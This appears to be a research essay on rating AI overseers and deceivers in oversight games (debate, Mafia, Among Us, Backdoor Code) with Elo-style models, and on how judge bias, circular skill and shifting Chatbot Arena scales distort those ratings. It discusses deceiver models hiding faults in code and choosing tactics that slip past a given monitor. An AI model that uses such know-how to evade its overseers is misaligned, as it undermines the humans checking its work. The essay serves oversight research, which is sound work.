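| Engels and colleagues, Mafia | One model per side | Detecting |
| Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, Among Us | Models mixed at random | Deceiving |
| Mirakhor, modified Among Us | One model per side | Detecting |
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, Werewolf | Models in randomly assigned roles | No clear difference |

Mirakhor's entry refers to the belief scores. Larger open models had higher belief scores for detection but not for deception. In that study and in Mafia, a stronger model replaces the whole group of detectors. In the study by Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, it replaces one crewmate in five, so dilution by the other crewmates should hide the most progress there.

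However, team composition can't fully explain the tilt towards deception, which also appeared when one model played all the crewmates and another played all the impostors. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 400 such games with Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Phi-4. Llama did better as the impostors and Phi-4 did better as the crew. This is only one pair of models, though, and Phi-4 may be particularly good as a crewmate.

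The tasks could explain part of that strength. A crew can win Among Us by finishing its tasks, so a small model that completes them efficiently may earn a good detection rating without catching anyone. Mafia villagers cannot win this way. Mirakhor's version also has tasks, but its detection score depends only on what the players believe. Planning a kill and escaping unseen require navigation skill, which may account for some of the reasoning models' high deception ratings.

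Golechha and Garriga-Alonso have published summaries of all 2,054 games, so other researchers could test the effect of team size directly. They could replace the single impostor's rating in the formula with the average of both impostors' ratings, then fit all the ratings together. If reasoning models still lie above the line, dilution isn't the reason. Excluding the games the crew won by completing tasks would be a less reliable check, because a crew often finishes its tasks only after ejecting an impostor or avoiding being killed.

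## Where one rating per player is not enough

An Elo fit assumes that a player's strength is the same in every match, regardless of the opponent or judge. When that assumption fails, the fit still produces ratings. Some failures distort only the rating gaps between players, while others cause the wrong player to be ranked first.

### The judge sets the scale

Khan and colleagues reran their tournament with Claude 2.1 and then GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge instead of GPT-4-Turbo, which gave a separate set of ratings for each judge. The debaters' ratings covered a wider range under stronger judges, and some of the 20 debaters changed places in the ranking.

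A weak judge could narrow the range of ratings by deciding some debates on factors unrelated to the arguments, such as an answer's position. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest position bias. If a judge reads a transcript twice, with the answers swapped, and picks the same position both times, each debater gets half a win. Suppose this happens in 40% of debates, and the better debater wins 76% of the others. Its overall win rate is then 66%, and its rating lead shrinks from 200 points to 112.

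One remedy is to give each judge a sharpness, k, that multiplies every rating gap:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−k(E₁ − E₂) / 400))

A 200-point lead gives a debater a 76% win rate under a judge with k = 1 and 66% under a judge with k = 0.56. Giving each judge its own k corrects the spread in win rates, but it can't explain why debaters rank differently under different judges, because every judge would still rank them in the same order. Modeling those differences requires a separate set of ratings for each judge.

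Changing the judge can change a model's score by far more than the published error margin. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) gives an example from Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares each model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. Gemini-2.5 beat the reference in 79.0% of comparisons with one judge and 49.1% with another, and fell from second place to eighth. Its Elo rating went from 230 points above the reference to 6 points below. The published margins were only 2 and 2.5 percentage points because they accounted for sampling error but not the choice of judge.

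Human judges may disagree with model judges about which debaters are close in strength. Khan and colleagues compared three debaters whose ratings they had averaged over the model judges:

| Debater | Rating from model judges | Predicted win rate against the next debater |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | 141 | 59% |
| Claude 2.1, best-of-4 | 79 | 69% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-16 | −60 | |

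With model judges, the larger gap was between the two lower-rated models. With human judges, those two produced very similar results, and GPT-4-Turbo did clearly better than both. It was more persuasive as a consultant, and its debates led to more accurate verdicts. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and models differ in what persuades them.

That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment did not produce human Elo ratings. The three debaters never faced each other before human judges. Each debated itself, so the judges' accuracy reflects the advantage of holding the right answer, not the debater's overall persuasiveness. The consultancy results are more relevant because a consultant's success depends on persuading the judge. But the two lower-rated debaters argued over different questions than GPT-4-Turbo did, and there were only 519 judgements on them.

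If the ratings from model judges also hold for human judges, Claude should win 69% of its debates against GPT-3.5-Turbo. A direct test would need only about a hundred human-judged debates on different questions. That would measure the win rate with a standard error of about five percentage points, enough to tell 69% from 50%.

A debater's rating also depends on the model that selects its arguments. When Khan and colleagues tried GPT-4-Base as the selector, they plotted the judge's accuracy against the old ratings, and they acknowledge that the debaters' skill may have changed. The outdated ratings could therefore partly explain the weaker trend in that trial.

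### Judges and debaters from the same family

Kenton and colleagues suspected that their Gemini judges underrated GPT-3.5, which would extend an earlier finding that models tend to rate their own text more highly.

A single rating per debater cannot represent a judge's preference for a particular debater, because that preference depends on both of them. Suppose a Google debater and an OpenAI debater are equally good, and each company's judge favours its own debater by 100 Elo points. The Google debater then wins 64% of debates before the Google judge and 36% before the OpenAI judge. Pooling the results gives the debaters equal ratings and a predicted win rate of 50%, which is 14 percentage points off for either judge. Using only the Google judge is arguably worse, because the ratings will fit that judge's results perfectly but wrongly show the Google debater as 100 points stronger.

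Kenton and colleagues rated debaters only with Gemini judges, so we can't tell from their results how much of a debater's rating reflects skill and how much reflects favouritism by the judges. GPT-3.5 may just debate worse than its general capability suggests.

Khan and colleagues' tournament is better suited to testing whether judges favor debaters from their own model family, because it had 12 GPT debaters, 8 Claude debaters and judges from both families. They found no clear sign that judges ranked debaters built on their own base model more highly. This preference is therefore still only suspected in debate, and there is some evidence against it.

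Researchers could estimate the preference by adding one number, b, to the fit. A debater's lead would go up by b points when it shares a family with the judge and down by b when its opponent does. This requires judges from at least two families. In the four-game study, Engels and colleagues had models from several companies play both Guard and Houdini, so researchers could use the results to check whether Guards do unusually well or badly against their own family. Estimating b from all the same-family pairings together needs much less data than estimating a separate correction for each pair.

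### Skill that runs in a circle

Suppose debater A beats debater B in 76% of their debates, B beats debater C in 76%, and C beats A in 76%. Each wins half of its debates overall. The fit uses only those totals, so it gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every match, an error of 26 percentage points each time.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) uses rock, paper and scissors to show that one rating per player is not always enough, and gives an exact test for when it is. The test converts each win rate into a lead in points and adds up the leads around every group of three players. If one rating per player is enough, every total must be zero, because (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − A) = 0. Here the total is 200 + 200 + 200 = 600.

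They found a circle of this kind among Go programs. They fitted ratings to the results of eight programs, seven of them versions of AlphaGo, and looked closely at two of those versions and a program called Zen:

| Match | Actual win rate | Elo prediction | Multidimensional prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network against AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo with policy network against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
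| Zen against AlphaGo with value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. The last column comes from Balduzzi and colleagues' multidimensional Elo, which gives each player two extra numbers, a and b, besides its rating r. Player i's lead over player j is then

r_i − r_j + a_i b_j − b_i a_j

With all three ratings at zero, the following values reproduce the circle of debaters exactly:

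| Debater | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | −20 | −10 |

A's lead over B is 20 × 10 − 0 × 0 = 200 points. The same formula gives B a 200-point lead over C, and C a 200-point lead over A. Adding more pairs of numbers lets the model represent more complicated patterns.

Overseers and deceivers can't form such a circle, because overseers never play overseers, but the same problem appears in another shape. Say one overseer is good at spotting forged quotations and another at spotting broken logic, while deceiver X forges quotations and deceiver Y relies on bad logic:

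| | Against X | Against Y |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation specialist | 64% | 36% |
| Logic specialist | 36% | 64% |

All four players win half their games, so they all get the same rating. For two-sided data, Balduzzi and colleagues subtract each side's average and split the remainder into hidden abilities and the tasks that require them. In this example, one extra number per player is enough. The quotation specialist and X each get 10, and the logic specialist and Y each get −10. Multiplying an overseer's number by a deceiver's gives the lead of 100 or −100 points that is missing from the ratings.

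For safety, an overseer's catch rate against each kind of deception may matter more than its average. The ratings predict that the quotation specialist will catch either deceiver half the time. But a deceiver that could choose its method would use bad logic against that overseer, which would then catch it only 36% of the time.

Circles may be less common among the strongest players. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes earlier work that pictured many real games as a spinning top, with skill along the axis and the width showing the number of circles at each level. The spinning top is widest in the middle and narrowest at the highest skill. It is unknown whether debate and other oversight games have this shape, and the evidence from debate is limited. Khan and colleagues' published results contain a chain of matches that nearly satisfies the zero-sum test, but one chain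 provides little evidence about the other debaters.

*Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) points out that the extra numbers improve predictions but don't settle who is best. When players beat each other in a circle, there may be no best player, and an Elo ranking then depends on who else the organisers invite. If they enter a second copy of C in the example, B gains another opponent it usually beats, and A gains another it usually loses to. The fit then places B 92 points above A, even though A beats B in 76% of their debates. Near-copies are a realistic problem because researchers often enter several versions of one model, as Khan and colleagues did with seven versions of GPT-4-Turbo.

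Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging as a remedy. This method treats the table of results as a game in which each side picks a player, and finds a mix of players that no other choice can beat on average. Each player's score is its average result against that mix. In the example, A, B and C each make up a third of the mix. If a second copy of C were added, the two copies would share C's third and the scores would stay the same.

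### The wrong order without a circle

Elo can also misrank players even when one is clearly the best. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, describe a three-player game in which the first player beats both others and the second beats the third. Elo can get their order wrong when the first player wins narrowly and the second beats the third by a wide margin.

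Suppose player A beats each of players B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 91% of the time. If every pair plays equally often, A wins 55% of its games and B wins 68%. Elo therefore rates B 65 points above A and predicts that B will win 59% of their games, although B wins only 45%.

The ranking also depends on how often each pair of players meets. If the first two players meet ten times as often as either meets the third, the same win rates put the first player 21 points ahead. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) prove in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that Elo ranks players by their average win rate when all pairs are equally likely to meet, but that under other schedules it can give the wrong order even with unlimited data. The ranking from Khan and colleagues' Swiss tournament therefore lacks the guarantee that a full round-robin would give.

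Bertrand and colleagues propose a "disc" rating, which gives each player a strength u and a consistency v. When the game has no circles, player i's lead over player j is

v_i × v_j × (u_i − u_j)

The stronger player is always the favourite, and consistency determines by how much. A highly consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and reliably loses to stronger ones. These values fit the example:

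| Player | Strength | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| First | 400 | 0.0875 |
| Second | 200 | 2 |
| Third | 0 | 1 |

The second player leads the third by 2 × 1 × 200 = 400 points, which means a 91% win rate. The first player is the strongest of the three but leads each of the others by only 35 points, which means a 55% win rate.

Bertrand and colleagues tested disc ratings by hiding 20% of the results in tables from many games and having each method predict them. On average, disc ratings predicted the hidden results better than both Elo and multidimensional Elo, and they used fewer numbers per player than multidimensional Elo. The gains were largest in games with strong circular patterns. Extra numbers didn't improve predictions in Connect Four or a small version of Quoridor, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

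### When the simple rating still predicts well

Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight collections of real results, from tennis to Chatbot Arena, and rejected it for all eight. They fitted ratings to half of the games and checked whether those ratings improved a second fit to the other half. If the model were right, the second fit would already contain everything useful, so the ratings from the first half should add nothing.

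For Chatbot Arena, this version of the test did not reject the model, but a different version did (p = 0.001). With almost 1.5 million votes, a test can detect departures from the model that are too small to matter in practice.

They also measured how well each method predicted the next result. The scores below are average prediction losses, where lower is better and predicting even odds every time scores 0.693. The pairwise method predicts from two players' past win rate against each other.

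| Data | Average games per player | Elo | Multidimensional Elo | Pairwise win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |
| Hearthstone (a card game) | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |

Elo did better than richer models in tennis, where most players have few games, even though its assumptions are wrong. Tang and colleagues split the prediction loss into the error that the best possible ratings would still make and the error added by learning the ratings from limited data. A richer model reduces the first but increases the second. The richer models did better in Hearthstone, which had only 27 types of deck and thousands of games for each. On Chatbot Arena the methods were nearly tied, so whatever Elo leaves out there has little effect on the average prediction.

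A method that predicts well on average across all pairs can still be badly wrong about the cases that matter for oversight, such as a weak overseer facing a strong deceiver. Researchers can check for this by leaving the most lopsided pairings out of the fit and then predicting their results, as Bertrand and colleagues did with pairings in general.

### Right order, wrong distances

Kargi and Salinas asked whether ratings from model judges match those from human votes. They took 55 models from Chatbot Arena and had eight judges each compare about 25,000 pairs of answers. The judges scored every answer from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as factuality and clarity, and read each pair in both orders. The researchers counted the answer with the higher average score as the winner and fitted ratings as usual.

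The eight judges' rankings largely matched the human ranking, with rank correlations between 0.868 and 0.976, but their ratings differed from the human ones by averages of 27.5 to 63.4 points. Gemma4-26B produced the ranking closest to the human one, yet its ratings were still off by 55.9 points on average, so an accurate ranking doesn't guarantee accurate distances between ratings.

Every judge tended to overrate strong models and underrate weak ones. This exaggerates the rating gaps between models and makes predictions too confident. For example, if a true 400-point gap appears as 600, the weaker player's predicted chance of winning falls from 9% to 3%.

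Kargi and Salinas attribute most of the stretching to the fit counting close decisions as full wins. A judge's scores of 9 and 8 for two answers count the same as scores of 8 and 2. But human voters agreed with the judge's choice only 53% of the time when the scores were close, compared with 85% when the scores were far apart.

Their remedy replaces each win or loss with a probability:

P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs))

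where s is the difference in scores and β is a number they fit to human votes on other models. For the judge Qwen3-32B, β is 0.5, so a one-point difference counts as 62% of a win and a six-point difference as 95%. Averaged over the judges, the error fell from 45.9 points to 17.9, while the rankings barely changed.

They also use conformal prediction to give each rating a range. For models with known human ratings, they compare the judge's error with the error expected from sampling alone. They then find the multiple of the sampling error that would have covered the judge's error for about 90% of these models, and apply that multiple to new models. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, the new probabilities shrank the typical range from 261 points to 78. The coverage guarantee holds only if new models resemble the old ones, and the method does not remove a judge's preference for models from its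 own family.

The stretched scale is a problem when a model's verdict stands in for a person's. Khan and colleagues' ratings can accurately describe how GPT-4-Turbo judges debates even if people would judge differently. The error appears when someone uses them to predict how well a debater would persuade people. Debate judges could report their confidence, which would allow a similar correction, but someone would first have to collect human verdicts on the same debates.

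### Twenty debates per pair

Even a correct model needs enough games. For a win rate p measured over n games, the standard error of the lead, in Elo points, is about

174 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

Engels and colleagues used 20 questions from each collection in their debate game. If a judge and a debater meet 20 times and the true win rate is 50%, the measured rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points, or about 78 Elo points. Cutting the standard error to 10 Elo points for a single pair would take about 1,200 debates.

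The rating gap is even harder to estimate when players are unevenly matched. At a gap of 400 points, the standard error from 20 games is about 135 points. The weaker player will also lose all 20 games about 15% of the time, and the gap estimated from that pairing alone would then be infinite. Fitting all the pairings together avoids this, but only by assuming that the same ratings apply in every pairing.

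Pooling the pairs does help. If a judge meets 13 debaters and the errors are independent, the standard error of its average lead falls from 78 points to about 22. The errors aren't independent, however, because the judge sees the same 20 questions each time. The size of the problem depends on how strongly its results on the same question are correlated across debaters:

| Correlation between results on the same question | Standard error of the judge's average lead |
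|---|---|
| 0 | 22 points |
| 0.1 | 32 points |
| 0.3 | 46 points |
| 0.5 | 57 points |
| 1 | 78 points |

Nobody has published this correlation for the four-game study. Even a moderate value of 0.3 would double the error. Adding debaters would then help very little, whereas adding questions would reduce the error at any correlation.

The usual way of computing error bars can miss this. If researchers resample individual debates, they treat 13 debates on one question as 13 separate pieces of evidence. Resampling whole questions, along with all the debates on each, would give a more realistic range. Neither method reveals errors that repeat in every sample, such as a judge's bias or a stretched scale.

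With this little data, a separate rating for every judge-debater pair would mostly reflect noise, so a correction shared by many pairs is more practical. Suppose 30 pairs each have a judge and debater from the same model family, with 20 debates per pair. A 100-point family preference would shift win rates by about 14 percentage points, barely more than the standard error for one pair. Across all 600 debates, the standard error would be about two points if the errors were independent, and the shift would be easy to detect.

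### Measuring the reward for honesty directly

Some questions about oversight can be answered without ratings. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery propose the "agent score difference", which measures how much more a protocol rewards a model for telling the truth than for deceiving the judge. A protocol with a large positive difference gives the model a reason to be honest.

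In a simple version, the score is the share of cases in which the judge accepts the model's answer. If the judge accepts a consultant's answer 80% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong, the difference is 30 percentage points. If better arguments raise these figures to 90% and 60%, the consultant becomes more persuasive but the difference stays at 30 percentage points.

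With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Khan and colleagues report accuracies of 76% for debate and 54% for consultancy, which imply differences of 52 and 8 percentage points.

The measure captures much the same thing as the gap between a debater's rating when arguing for correct answers and its rating when arguing for incorrect ones, but it doesn't assume that one number describes a debater against every opponent. It still depends on the judge and the questions, and it requires an answer key. It also doesn't predict how a judge will do with a model it has never faced, so estimating an overseer's chances against a future system still requires ratings or some other way to extrapolate from past results.

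## From a general capability score to a game rating

A model has to play a game to get a rating in it. To estimate how an untested model would do as an overseer or a deceiver, researchers have to predict its rating from something they already know about it. Engels and colleagues predict this rating from the model's general Elo, which is its Chatbot Arena score, and fit a separate curve for each role in each game.

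### Flat, rising, flat again

They expect each curve to have three parts. Below some level of general capability, a model can't play at all, much as a toddler can't make legal chess moves, and becoming slightly more capable makes no difference. Above that level, extra capability improves its play. Eventually play can't get any better: two flawless tic-tac-toe players always draw, however intelligent they are. The equation is

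E(g) = E₁ + α × [ReLU(g − g₁) − ReLU(g − g₂)]

where g is general Elo and E(g) is game Elo. ReLU(x) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, so the first ReLU starts the rise at g₁ and the second stops it at g₂. Engels and colleagues call the curve a Double ReLU. Its four parameters are the rating on the lower plateau (E₁), the two turning points (g₁ and g₂) and the slope (α), which is the number of game points gained per point of general Elo. These determine the rating on the upper plateau, E₂, because

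α = (E₂ − E₁) / (g₂ − g₁)

Suppose E₁ is 0, the turning points are 1150 and 1300, and the slope is 2:

| General Elo | Game Elo |
|---|---|
| 1100 | 0 |
| 1200 | 100 |
| 1250 | 200 |
| 1300 | 300 |
| 1377 | 300 |

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the real rise may not be straight. A smooth S-shaped curve also has two plateaus and would probably fit their few models about as well. They also assume that E₂ is higher than E₁, so the full curve can't represent a rating that falls as capability rises. That could matter for debate, because Khan and colleagues' results imply that Houdini ratings on QuALITY should fall.

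### Choosing among four curves

Many sets of players won't show all three parts. Chess ratings among students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, would probably show no plateau at either end. Engels and colleagues therefore fit four versions of the curve and keep the one with the lowest Akaike information criterion (AIC):

AIC = 2(k − ln L)

where k is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood, the probability the fitted curve gives to the observed data. A straight line has two parameters, a line with one plateau (lower or upper) has three, and the full curve has four.

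An extra parameter lowers the AIC only if it multiplies the likelihood by more than e, or about 2.7. With 14 models and normally distributed errors of equal size, adding a plateau must reduce the sum of squared errors by at least 13%. A common correction for small samples would raise this requirement to about 25%. Without the correction, selecting by AIC may add a plateau that only fits noise. An upper plateau starting at 1300 would depend on just three models, ChatGPT-4o and two versions of Gemini 2.0.

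The AIC also can't detect a plateau that begins beyond the strongest model in the data. Suppose one curve is a straight line with a slope of 1, and another follows the same line up to a general Elo of 1400 and then stays flat. The strongest model scores 1377, so both curves fit the data equally well, and the line has the lower AIC because it has fewer parameters. But for a deceiver with a general Elo of 1600, the curves differ by 200 game points. If the line predicts that this deceiver beats a certain overseer 76% of the time, the curve with the plateau predicts an even match.

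In their forum post, Engels and colleagues advise practitioners to assume that game Elo rises linearly with general Elo and to measure the two slopes. This is reasonable within the range of models tested, but the better AIC of a linear fit there is not evidence that the relationship stays linear beyond that range.

Engels and colleagues report R² for each fit, the share of the variation in ratings that the curve accounts for. It helps show whether even the best of the four curves fits badly, but it is a poor guide when ratings don't depend on capability. A flat line has an R² of zero even when it describes the data correctly, so a low value for Houdinis in debate is only weak evidence that the line is wrong.

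### Counting to 21

Engels and colleagues used a game with a known solution to see whether all three parts would appear. Two players take turns counting upwards from 1, saying one to four numbers per turn, and whoever says "21" wins. Each model wrote a program that reads the moves so far and outputs the next one, and these programs played one another. A program lost if it crashed or took more than five seconds.

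The first player can always win by saying "1" and then ending later turns on 6, 11, 16 and 21. The next of these numbers is within reach whatever the opponent does.

The ratings showed all three parts for both players. They were flat among the weakest models, which often broke the rules, then rose in a roughly straight line, and were flat again among the strongest models, which reliably played the winning strategy. On the upper plateau, first players had higher ratings than second players, as the solution implies. A first player that never lost would have an infinite rating under the Elo model, so the height of that plateau probably reflects occasional faulty programs or limits in the fitting procedure.

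A few first players did not fit the curve. Engels and colleagues suggest that the Chatbot Arena score may be the cause, because some models gain points by writing answers people like, without being more intelligent. Another possible explanation is that the game also tests programming, and a model can be better at programming than at chatting. Plotting the same ratings against scores on a programming test would help distinguish the two explanations.

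The experiment shows that the curve can appear and that Arena scores order models well enough to reveal it. It is much weaker evidence that oversight games will show the same shape. Counting to 21 has a lower plateau because broken programs lose automatically, and an upper one because a simple perfect strategy exists. Backdoor Code is the oversight game most like Counting to 21, since a Houdini whose faults don't work also loses automatically, and its rating could level off once all its faults work.

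Nobody knows a strategy that catches every liar in Mafia, and however skilled a detector is, a better liar can make its task harder. In debate, the rating of a judge that became perfect would rise without limit unless something capped its accuracy. If the answer key were wrong for 10% of questions, for instance, a judge that always picked the true answer would win 90% of the time, and its rating would level off about 382 points above the debaters' ratings. An upper plateau in debate might therefore be due to bad questions.

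### What a Chatbot Arena score measures

Chatbot Arena's operators convert people's votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, so the gap between two models' scores predicts how often people will prefer one model's answers to the other's. The 14 models in the four-game study span 274 points, which implies that people would prefer the strongest model's answers to the weakest's 83% of the time, excluding ties.

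That score measures general capability only to the extent that people prefer the answers of more capable models. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, rather than how well a model performs in long tasks where mistakes matter. If so, the horizontal axis partly measures a skill that Houdinis use in the games. A rising Houdini line could then mean that models good at pleasing voters are also good at persuading other models, whatever their general intelligence.

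Length and formatting also influence votes. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by the leaderboard's operators, adjusted for both. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet drew level with the version of ChatGPT-4o then on the leaderboard. ChatGPT-4o is the strongest model in the four-game study, so its position on the axis may be partly due to style.

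Errors in the general capability scores, plotted on the horizontal axis, make a fitted line too shallow. The published margins for the 14 scores are only 2 to 8 points, too small to matter much, but they cover only sampling error. They don't cover the difference between how well liked a model is and how capable it is. If that difference is random with a standard deviation of 40 points, the measured slopes are about a quarter too shallow. The Guard and Houdini slopes would shrink by the same proportion, so the steeper one would still be steeper.

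### The dispute over the leaderboard

Some distortions are unlikely to be random. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of two million comparisons and concluded that Chatbot Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company whose models appear on the leaderboard.

The main complaint in "The Leaderboard Illusion" is that companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. The paper traces 27 private versions to Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google between January and March 2025. In the paper's simulations, choosing the best version raised the published score by about 100 points with 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points with 20 versions in another. The gain depends on how much the versions are assumed to differ.

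Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real leaderboard. Two identical copies of a small Cohere model received scores of 1052 and 1069, and two different versions of a larger one received 1059 and 1097. The 17-point difference between the identical copies is unsurprising with so few votes, and their margins of error overlap. The 38-point difference between the two versions of the larger model is about 2.2 standard errors, which is harder to explain by chance.

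LMArena rejected many of these claims in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said any company could submit as many versions as the system could handle, under a policy public since March 2024. It estimated the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would disappear as new votes came in. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena also planned to mark the score as provisional until it received 2,000 fresh votes.

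The programmer Simon Willison thought the operators' early replies on social media avoided the central point. He argued that letting companies pick their best score and withdraw the rest rewards them for gaming the leaderboard and hides how well their other attempts did.

The two estimates differ so widely partly because they assume different things about the versions. Suppose 50 versions are equally good and each has 3,000 votes. By the standard error formula for ratings, the luckiest should be rated roughly 14 points too high, close to the operators' estimate of 11, and new votes would correct the error. But if one version really is better at pleasing voters, more votes won't erase its lead. LMArena thinks the benchmark is working as intended in this case, because it helps companies find their best model. However, the same gain distorts predictions of game ratings unless the version that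 pleases voters more also plays better as a Guard or Houdini.

An 11-point error would hardly affect the curves. If the strongest model's score were 11 points too high, a line from the weakest model to the strongest would be about 4% too shallow. A 50-point error would make it 18% too shallow.

Training on Arena data could have a larger effect. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of one model, changing only the share of training data that came from Chatbot Arena, and compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard. They also ran the copies on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

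| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The increase in win rate was equivalent to about 200 Elo points, while knowledge did not improve. LMArena objected that Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and uses a model as its judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. The objection is fair, especially since Kargi and Salinas found that changing the judge can move an Arena-Hard rating by more than 200 points. The training may also have taught the model to follow instructions better, which MMLU wouldn't detect. Even so, the experiment shows that a preference score can rise substantially without a matching gain in knowledge.

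Singh and colleagues estimate that 61.4% of the leaderboard's data went to companies with proprietary models. The leaderboard's operators put the share for open models at 40.9%, which roughly agrees. In the four-game study, the six proprietary models have an average score of 1280, compared with 1187 for the eight open ones, and they have the four highest scores. If access to Arena data raised the proprietary models' scores without improving their play, all the fitted slopes are too shallow.

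### A scale that moves

Chatbot Arena compares models on whatever people ask that month. Singh and colleagues report that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. They also count 205 models out of 243 in support of their finding that the operators had stopped showing most older models to voters, often without announcing it.

A retired model's score therefore reflects an earlier mix of prompts. Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths varied by task. One beat another 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. When they retired a model before the second task became common, the final ranking of the four changed. A curve fitted to old and new models together may combine scores that reflect different mixes of tasks.

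The operators keep scores comparable over time by holding one model's score constant. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, that model is Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114. This fixes the constant that could otherwise be added to every score, but the gaps between models can still widen or narrow when the voters, prompts or rules change. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) records one such change in September 2025, when the operators began filtering out image requests that users had mistakenly sent to text models.

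In the four-game study, ChatGPT-4o has a score of 1377. By October 2025, the version of ChatGPT-4o dated 26 March 2025 had a score of 1440 on LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*, 11 points behind the leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 63-point difference between the two ChatGPT-4o scores could come from a better version of the model, a change in the scale, or both.

The highest score has gone up since then. In autumn 2026, Arena listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 1527, seven points ahead of the second-place model. IBM's small Granite 4.1 8B had 1305, nearly the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's 1310 in the four-game study. Small models have improved, but the two scores come from different editions of the leaderboard, so it is hard to tell how much of the similarity is real.

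If the scale had stayed the same between October 2025 and autumn 2026, the leading score would have risen by 76 points. A 76-point lead means that people prefer the newer model's answers 61% of the time. Capability may have grown by more than this suggests, because voters can reward only improvements they notice. A model that got much better at hiding faults in programs might gain no Arena points. Its game rating would then rise much faster than its general Elo, and a line fitted to earlier models would underestimate its game rating. Human preference is therefore least reliable as a measure of capability for systems that people can no longer judge well, which are the systems scalable oversight is meant for.

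### The units of a slope

A slope of 1.5 means that one Arena point goes with 1.5 game points. If the operators stretched the Arena scale by a factor c, every slope would be divided by c and both turning points multiplied by it. Take two models 200 Arena points apart:

| | Original scale | Scale stretched by 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena gap between the two models | 200 | 250 |
| Slope | 1.5 | 1.2 |
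| Game gap between the two models | 300 | 300 |

The games and their win rates are the same in both columns, but a 400-point Arena gap refers to a different pair of models in each. Suppose the overseer and the deceiver are evenly matched when their Arena scores are equal, and the deceiver's rating has the slope in the table. A deceiver 400 Arena points above its overseer then leads by 600 game points on the original scale and 480 on the stretched one, so the overseer's chance of success is 3% in the first case and 6% in the second.

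A real change in the scale may stretch some gaps more than others. If 30% of voters chose at random, a model with a true lead of 200 points over another would win 68% of their direct comparisons and appear to lead by 132. A true lead of 400 would appear as 226, so the first 200 points would shrink by a third and the next 200 by more than half. A game rating that rose linearly with the true scores would then bend upwards when plotted against the measured ones, so the shape of the curve also depends on the index.

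A slope of 1 has no special significance, because Arena points and game points are different units, although Engels and colleagues describe slopes below 1 as small returns to general capability and slopes above 1 as large ones. More luck in a game, for example, lowers both the Houdini slope and the Guard slope. The ratio of the Houdini slope to the Guard slope within one game is more informative, because stretching either scale uniformly doesn't change it.

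Intercepts need similar care. A line's intercept is its height at an Arena score of zero, far below the score of any model in the study. Suppose the Guards' line has a slope of 0.3, the Houdinis' line has a slope of 1.3, and the Guards lead by 300 points at an Arena score of 1100. At zero, the Guards would lead by 1,400. Subtracting 1,000 from every Arena score would reduce their lead at zero to 400 without changing the models. Engels and colleagues recommend games in which Guards have the higher intercept, but this advice makes sense only if it refers to a particular Arena score, such as that of the weakest model tested.

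### Which slope is steeper

Engels and colleagues plot the fitted curves with their R² values and discuss the slopes in words, but they don't give a table of slopes and intercepts. Backdoor Code is the only one of the four games where the line is steeper for Houdinis than for Guards.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is another possible measure of capability. The research organisation Epoch AI builds it from results on many benchmarks, so it depends on scored tasks rather than on which answers people like. Switching from one index to another would change the size of every slope, but for straight lines there is a simple way to tell whether it would also change the order of the slopes within a game.

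A model's Guard rating minus its Houdini rating determines how often it should catch a copy of itself. Both lines use the same models and the same horizontal axis, so the slope of this difference equals the Guard slope minus the Houdini slope. The Guard line is therefore steeper exactly when models higher on the index tend to be better at catching themselves. These differences come entirely from the games, so a new index would move the models along the axis without changing the differences.

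The order in Backdoor Code would probably stay the same under a different index, because the two slopes are far apart and the new index would have to reverse a strong trend. The order in Mafia is less certain because both ratings rise. The most useful models to check are those that rank high with voters but lower on tests, or the reverse. The choice of index matters if these models are also unusually good or bad at catching themselves.

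A new index would not make slopes comparable between games, because their points would still differ in size.

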